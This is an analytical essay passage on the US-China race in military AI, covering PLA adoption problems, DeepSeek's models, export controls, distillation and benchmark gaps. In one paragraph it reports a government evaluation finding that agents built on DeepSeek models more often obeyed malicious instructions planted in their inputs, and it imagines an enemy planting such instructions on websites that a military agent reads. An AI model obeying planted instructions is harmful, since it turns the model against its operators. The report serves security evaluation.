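Bresnick's June 2024 study of Chinese journal articles focused more on armed forces. He found the articles by searching a database for AI paired with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". Of the 59 articles that discussed obstacles, 16 came from the defence industry, 12 from civilian universities, and others from the PLA and its academies.

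Bresnick found that most of these writers thought the United States was ahead in the military use of AI. A group at Tsinghua University described China's military AI as "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers, though Bresnick thought this was perhaps an overstatement.

Data was a large part of the problem. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data existed only on paper. China had not fought a war for over four decades, so it had no recent combat data, and its exercises were a poor substitute. Others wrote that Chinese sensors were much worse than the best foreign ones, that jamming could cut the links between drones and their operators, and that underwater vehicles could barely communicate. The PLA also lacked common technical standards, so its systems developed in what one writer called "scattered and chaotic conditions", and it had no settled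 way to test whether an AI system could be trusted.

Bresnick noted that the American military also struggles with trustworthy AI, data management and secure networks, but he did not compare the two militaries systematically. The complaints about sensors, standards and combat data seemed more specific to China. His list therefore shows that the PLA had real difficulties adopting AI, but not that they were greater than the Pentagon's.

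The study came out when American opinion already favoured the United States, and it seemed to confirm that view. Yet the articles date from 2020 to 2022, and nearly all of them appeared before the chip controls. While Allison, Schmidt and the national commission were warning that China would soon overtake the United States, most of these Chinese specialists believed that their own side was behind. The lag they described cannot have resulted from the controls or from ChatGPT.

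John Lee reached a similar judgement in *Overtaking on the Curve?*, a survey of Chinese defence AI. He wrote that many foreign analysts, and seemingly most Chinese ones, thought the PLA was still far from any revolutionary use of AI and was struggling with institutional reform.

### Wang and Moore disagree

Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee in July 2023 that victory would go to the country that could "most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into warfighting". He was talking about military adoption, which was a better focus than comparing chatbots, as others did.

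Wang's evidence was weaker. According to AFCEA's *AI*, he said that China would spend roughly three times as much on AI that year as the US government and had launched 79 large language models since 2020. The number of models means little if most were as disappointing as those Toner and her colleagues described. His estimate that the PLA devoted one to two per cent of its budget to AI is close to CSET's 1.9 per cent, but CSET's figure was a share of contracts, not of spending. CSET's estimate of the PLA's spending on AI, at least $1.6 billion, would be about 0.8 per cent of China's official defence budget for 2021. CSET also found that the two militaries spent roughly the same amount on AI, but its Chinese figure was a minimum, so Wang may still have been right that China was spending more.

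Wang also described an American advantage in data. The Pentagon produced more than 22 terabytes a day, and the witnesses thought the PLA had nothing on that scale. He added that most of the Pentagon's data went to waste. If so, the United States was failing to use the kind of data that the Dalian researchers wanted.

The second warning came from Andrew Moore, a former Google executive who advised US Central Command on AI. At a Pentagon symposium in February 2024, he said China had outperformed American hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud-computing services, in "two application areas". The Washington Times (2024) reported this as China having pulled ahead in some areas. Moore did not name the areas, so outsiders could not check the claim, and he was comparing China with companies such as Google and Amazon, not with the American armed forces. He ranked large language models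 only fourth among his worries about what the Chinese military might do. Moore may have known something he could not say in public, but he was also building a start-up to serve national-security customers.

At the same event Wang said the Chinese had "caught up" on language models, though American companies still built the best ones. He cited a model from Kai-Fu Lee's new company, calling it the best open-source model of its size. Three months later Schmidt put the American lead at two or three years. Their assessments differed partly because Wang was comparing a model with others of its size, while Schmidt seems to have meant the most advanced models.

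### Whether open societies have the advantage

Once the United States seemed to be ahead, people began to attribute its lead to its political system. The most direct explanation was Chinese censorship. A chatbot can produce text on any subject, and Chinese developers have to keep theirs from producing text that the government forbids. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Chinese draft rules of April 2023 would have required developers to verify that their training material was true. At the July hearing Klon Kitchen, a technology consultant, argued that content controls and repression would "compromise or bias much of the data" that China collected.

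Allison and Schmidt had thought that the state's demand for face recognition gave Chinese companies an advantage. In CSET's *Will China overtake the U.S. on AI?*, Toner agreed that the government had given Chinese companies access to its enormous sets of facial images, but cited this as part of the reason they had concentrated on surveillance while American companies worked on other things.

Censorship handicaps public chatbots, but it should matter much less to the PLA, whose models need not interact with the public. Sonar recordings contain no political content to censor, and targeting systems don't produce any.

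Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University and one of Toner's co-authors, made a broader argument to the Senate intelligence committee in September 2023. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023) distinguished a country's capacity to invent a technology from its capacity to spread it through the economy, which Ding called diffusion. He argued that diffusion was the better guide to long-term growth, and that analysts had overrated the Soviet Union because they looked at its inventions. Ding came to the opposite conclusion from Kai-Fu Lee, who had thought China would win because applying AI would matter more than inventing it.

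To test the idea, Ding divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries, into two groups. On indicators of invention, such as the quality of the top three universities, China's average rank was 13.8 and the United States' was 11.9. On indicators of diffusion, such as links between universities and businesses, China's average rank was 47.2 and the United States' was 26.9. In 2018, the adoption rate for cloud computing was also more than twice as high among American firms as among Chinese firms. Ding counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. He acknowledged that mobile payments and high-speed rail had spread very quickly in China.

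These figures are good evidence against forecasts that relied on papers, patents and famous companies, but weaker evidence about the effect of regime type. Poorer countries generally adopt business technology more slowly, and China is much poorer per head than the United States. India, a democracy, ranked below China on the index of access to communications technology that Ding also cited. Ding did not attribute China's weakness to autocracy.

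He also told the senators that his argument had "less bearing" on military power, where being first may matter more. But he noted that a military can be the first to field an advanced system and still be slow to spread it through its branches. The paper records and missing standards described in Bresnick's articles look like this kind of problem. A government controls its whole army, though, and if it can order every unit to use the same data format, it might spread a technology through its forces faster than through millions of private firms.

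The argument about command applies more directly to war. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick wrote that the PLA's centralised decision-making might limit its use of AI systems that advise commanders. If such a system found a gap in the enemy's defences that would close in ten minutes, a battalion commander with authority to act could exploit it, but one who had to ask permission probably could not. In 2017, Elsa Kania had expected the same problem from commanders who micromanage. But AI could also give a central headquarters enough information to decide well for everyone, and nobody has seen the PLA use these systems in a war. Armies that serve dictatorships can also delegate, as the German army did in 1940 when it gave junior officers wide freedom to act.

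The chip controls make it even harder to draw conclusions about regime type from a US lead. If the United States leads partly because it keeps chips from China, its lead depends partly on who controls the supply. That supply can't be credited only to open societies. American companies design the chips and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, but Samsung entered the memory-chip business in 1983, under South Korea's military-backed government, and Taiwan was still under martial law when the chipmaker TSMC was founded in 1987.

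The controls treated Alibaba differently because of where it was headquartered, not because of the type of government in the country where the chips would go. CSET explained that under the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security would probably refuse to let Nvidia sell an H100 to a subsidiary of the Chinese company in Saudi Arabia, but would probably allow the sale to a French company's subsidiary there, even though Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy.

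## The reassessment after DeepSeek's models of 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released two language models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. It reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that V3 performed about as well as leading American models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, teaching it to write out its reasoning and rewarding it for correct answers. OpenAI had released its first model of this kind only four months before R1. Both DeepSeek models were open-weight, so anyone could download and run them.

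R1 attracted far more attention than V3, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had come close to the best American models eight months after Eric Schmidt put the American lead at two or three years. The company said training V3 had cost less than $6 million.

### What the cost figure covers

Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, chips that Nvidia could sell to China under the 2022 export rule. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, for a total of $5.576 million. About 2.664 million of those hours went on pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). With 2,048 chips running at once, that stage took about 54 days.

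At $3 an hour the total would have been $8.4 million. A bigger problem is that the $5.6 million covers only the final training run. It leaves out salaries and, as DeepSeek noted, earlier research and trial runs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. If so, V3's final run used about 4 per cent of them. Comparisons of the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending set one training run against a whole company's budget.

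*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a fairer comparison, with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Training that model took 30.84 million chip-hours, eleven times as many as V3, on better chips, yet it performed no better. Most of the difference probably comes from V3's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, while Llama uses all 405 billion, which is also eleven times as many. DeepSeek's engineers also had the chips exchange data while calculating. This made up for much of the H800's main weakness, its slower connections to other chips. Nvidia had slowed these connections to comply with the export rule.

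### Whether the export controls had failed

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers short of computing power had learned to use it more efficiently. V3's handling of slow connections fits this account. But a shortage can make a company more efficient and still leave it worse off than it would have been with more chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, said that money had never been the company's problem but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were.

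Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, thought V3 was roughly what anyone should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. He judged V3 close to, but somewhat worse than, American models seven to ten months older, and thought a model of its quality should by then cost about an eighth as much as they had. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so he considered V3 to be on the existing trend at best. R1 impressed him less because companies were still spending so little on training models to reason that an increase from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and any company with a good base model could afford that.

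Amodei argued that the controls were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips, a purchase much harder to hide. But if DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals, as he believed, the controls had done little to slow it by January 2025, and the case for them rested on his forecast.

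The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Its report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, was published on 30 September 2025. The best American model won on almost all the benchmarks, and it solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. One American model did similar work to DeepSeek's at 35 per cent lower cost. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, were twelve times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted in their material when built on DeepSeek's most secure model as when built on the American models. If an army used such an agent to read foreign websites, an enemy could plant instructions there.

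CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, and the commerce secretary announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". The tests look sound, but they covered only one Chinese company. They also can't show that the controls caused the lag, which began before the controls did.

### The model gap by 2026

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the newest measurement, put DeepSeek's latest model about eight months behind the American frontier in May 2026. CAISI adapted a method from educational testing, assuming that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. V4 Pro scored 800 for ability and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about twelve. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which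 V4 Pro had an even chance.

The gap was tiny in mathematics, where V4 Pro scored between 96 and 97 per cent on three tests, but it solved 32 per cent of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-5.5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had matched American models only two months old. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included private ones, which a developer can't train for. DeepSeek had also gained on price, and V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

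Paul Scharre, who had written in 2023 that America could win the AI race, argued in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) that the two countries were at "essentially technological parity", with Chinese models only a few months behind. He cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by three months.

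| Date | Source | American lead | What the estimate concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | At least two to three years | Language models, in Chinese researchers' opinion |
| May 2024 | Schmidt | Two to three years | AI in general |
| January 2025 | Amodei | Seven to ten months | DeepSeek-V3 |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI, cited by Scharre | Three months | Open-weight models from any country |
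| May 2026 | NIST | About eight months | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| June 2026 | Scharre | A few months | Chinese models in general |

China can hardly have gained more than a year in the eight months between Schmidt's estimate and Amodei's, so Schmidt's figure was probably too high when he gave it. Since January 2025, estimates of the American lead have stayed below a year, with no clear trend. The American advantage in compute remains much larger. In *Foreign Affairs*, Colin Kahl estimated that American companies had roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 per cent.

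### How much of the progress is distillation

Distillation is one explanation for how China keeps up with so much less compute. A developer puts many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the expensive research. Scharre thinks Chinese companies do this on such a scale that it "functionally negates" the American advantage in the most advanced AI.

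Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), and found that developers were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, which it is. DeepSeek, for example, distilled V3's reasoning ability from one of its own R1 models. But American companies' terms of service forbid customers to use their models' output to build competitors. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have also built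 products on Chinese open models.

The two people familiar with Chinese developers are probably closer to the truth. Distillation can't explain V3's efficient use of its chips, because a chatbot's answers don't show how its owner trained it. Distillation may explain more of the later progress. A company that learns from its rival's latest model will tend to stay a few months behind, which is roughly what has happened since early 2025, though a shortage of chips could have the same effect.

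Sebastian Elbaum argued in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026) that adversaries need not break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can copy the abilities of the public models those systems are built on. This is true of general abilities such as summarising reports or writing code, but copying them doesn't give the PLA the Pentagon's classified data or staff who have used the system in a war.

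### What the PLA has ordered and what it has fielded

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), provides the best evidence on the PLA's suppliers. It draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the fifteen largest winners were state-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing ties to the military. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, close to three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. Very few of these companies were under American sanctions.

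The PLA was buying more, publishing 1,249 of these notices from May to December 2024, up a fifth from 1,039 in the same months of 2023. The 2,090 contracts with a stated value totaled only $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The true total must be much larger, because classified contracts are missing. Nearly all of the notices appeared before V3, so DeepSeek's success cannot explain the rise.

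The PLA soon sought tools based on DeepSeek's models. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents for such tools from a six-month period. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to a firm in Shanxi province whose equipment runs mainly on Huawei's processors, so the PLA can use at least some of these tools without American chips. Recorded Future (2025), a company that analyses security threats, judged that the PLA had "very likely rapidly adopted" DeepSeek's models and was probably using them for intelligence work.

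Chinese military researchers proposed using the models for electronic warfare and drones, and a senior designer of the J-15 and J-35 fighters said his team was already using DeepSeek in its research. But researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy wrote that R1 was too large for small autonomous vehicles and that V3, which they considered more compact, sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and the two are the same size, which suggests that some of the PLA's writers did not yet know the models well. Cheung and Lau called adoption "nascent".

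These sources are much better evidence of intentions than of working weapons. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals, which show what the PLA wants to acquire. Reuters reported on the P60, a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco, but could not establish whether companies had built all the products in the documents it reviewed. The PLA displayed actual hardware at the September 2025 parade in Beijing, including uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and jets designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft, but the parade did not show how well the software worked.

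### Two assessments from 2026

By March 2026, Sam Bresnick, who had catalogued the PLA's difficulties in 2024, was more worried. In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, he, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul wrote that the PLA was building prototypes to pilot vehicles, track ships and select targets on land, at sea and in space. Many procurement requests set short deadlines, which let the PLA try many cheap ideas and drop the failures. They concluded that "the PLA is delivering", although their evidence was largely procurement requests, which cannot show that anything was delivered.

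Some experts still thought the United States was ahead because it had more computing power, technical talent and experience of war, while the PLA was still short of military data, such as recordings of foreign radar signals. They expected that China's efforts would keep the gap between the two militaries narrow.

Scharre was more pessimistic about the American position, and much of his evidence came from the war between the United States and Iran earlier that year. American forces had used language models to rank targets and plan strikes, probably the first significant use of such models in battle. Their use in the war is better evidence of adoption than anything known about the PLA. But Scharre expected China's military to have equally capable models within months, and he thought the Pentagon was poor at buying cheap weapons in quantity. A programme meant to field thousands of autonomous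 systems had produced hundreds. The US Army was acquiring 50,000 drones, while Ukraine was making four million a year.

Scharre argued that wars usually depend on how well each side uses technology that both have. Britain developed aircraft carriers first but gave control of naval aviation to the air force and fell behind Japan and the United States. He also cited a study by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that the technological gap between opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 averaged less than three years. If gaps of that size were normal and did not settle wars, an eight-month lead in language models should not settle one either.

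Scharre's conclusion about parity goes further than his evidence. Access to a good model doesn't give an army the computing power to run it for thousands of users at once, and he considered compute essential for using AI at scale. He therefore wanted to restore the ban on selling advanced chips to China after the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026. In his essay for Perry World House, Bresnick also criticised the relaxation of the controls.

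### What people inferred about autocracy and democracy

DeepSeek weakened the argument that an autocracy could only copy. Its engineers had made original improvements under an authoritarian government and with restricted access to chips. The objection is that the Chinese state had little to do with their work. According to *War on the Rocks*, DeepSeek at first avoided outside capital and state money to protect its global ambitions from Beijing, and has since moved closer to the state mainly because it needs compute. In 2026 it was in talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by a state-backed fund. Its early success is better evidence for private competition than for central direction, though it shows that an autocracy can leave room for such a company. A better test, which has only begun, is whether DeepSeek remains as inventive with the state as an investor.

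Others concluded that open-weight models would prevent any country, whatever its form of government, from keeping a lead for long. The PLA can download both DeepSeek's models and American open-weight models. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, and notes that many of these companies' models were trained on American-designed chips. But developers choose whether to release their weights. Anthropic and OpenAI delayed the release of models they thought criminals could use for cyberattacks, and Scharre hoped that such restrictions, together with action against distillation, could extend a three-month lead to eighteen months.

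The most common conclusion was that the contest had moved from building models to adopting them. Jeffrey Ding had made a similar argument about economies in 2023. Some American officials feared that this shift favoured China. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China* that when the Chinese make something a national priority, "they can dictate top down". But getting officers to use software well is harder than ordering an army to buy it, and Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul wrote that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's own chain of command. The three researchers feared that the PLA would use AI as a substitute for its inexperienced officers and therefore misread an opponent's signals in a crisis. The Pentagon has also issued orders from the top. It gave three million people access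 to language models and reported that over one million had used them.

Adoption may also matter less in cyber operations than elsewhere. Drones require factories and trained operators, but a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software needs little else to carry out an attack. NIST found some of the largest gaps between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 in hacking, so an eight-month lead could matter more there than in any other part of military AI.
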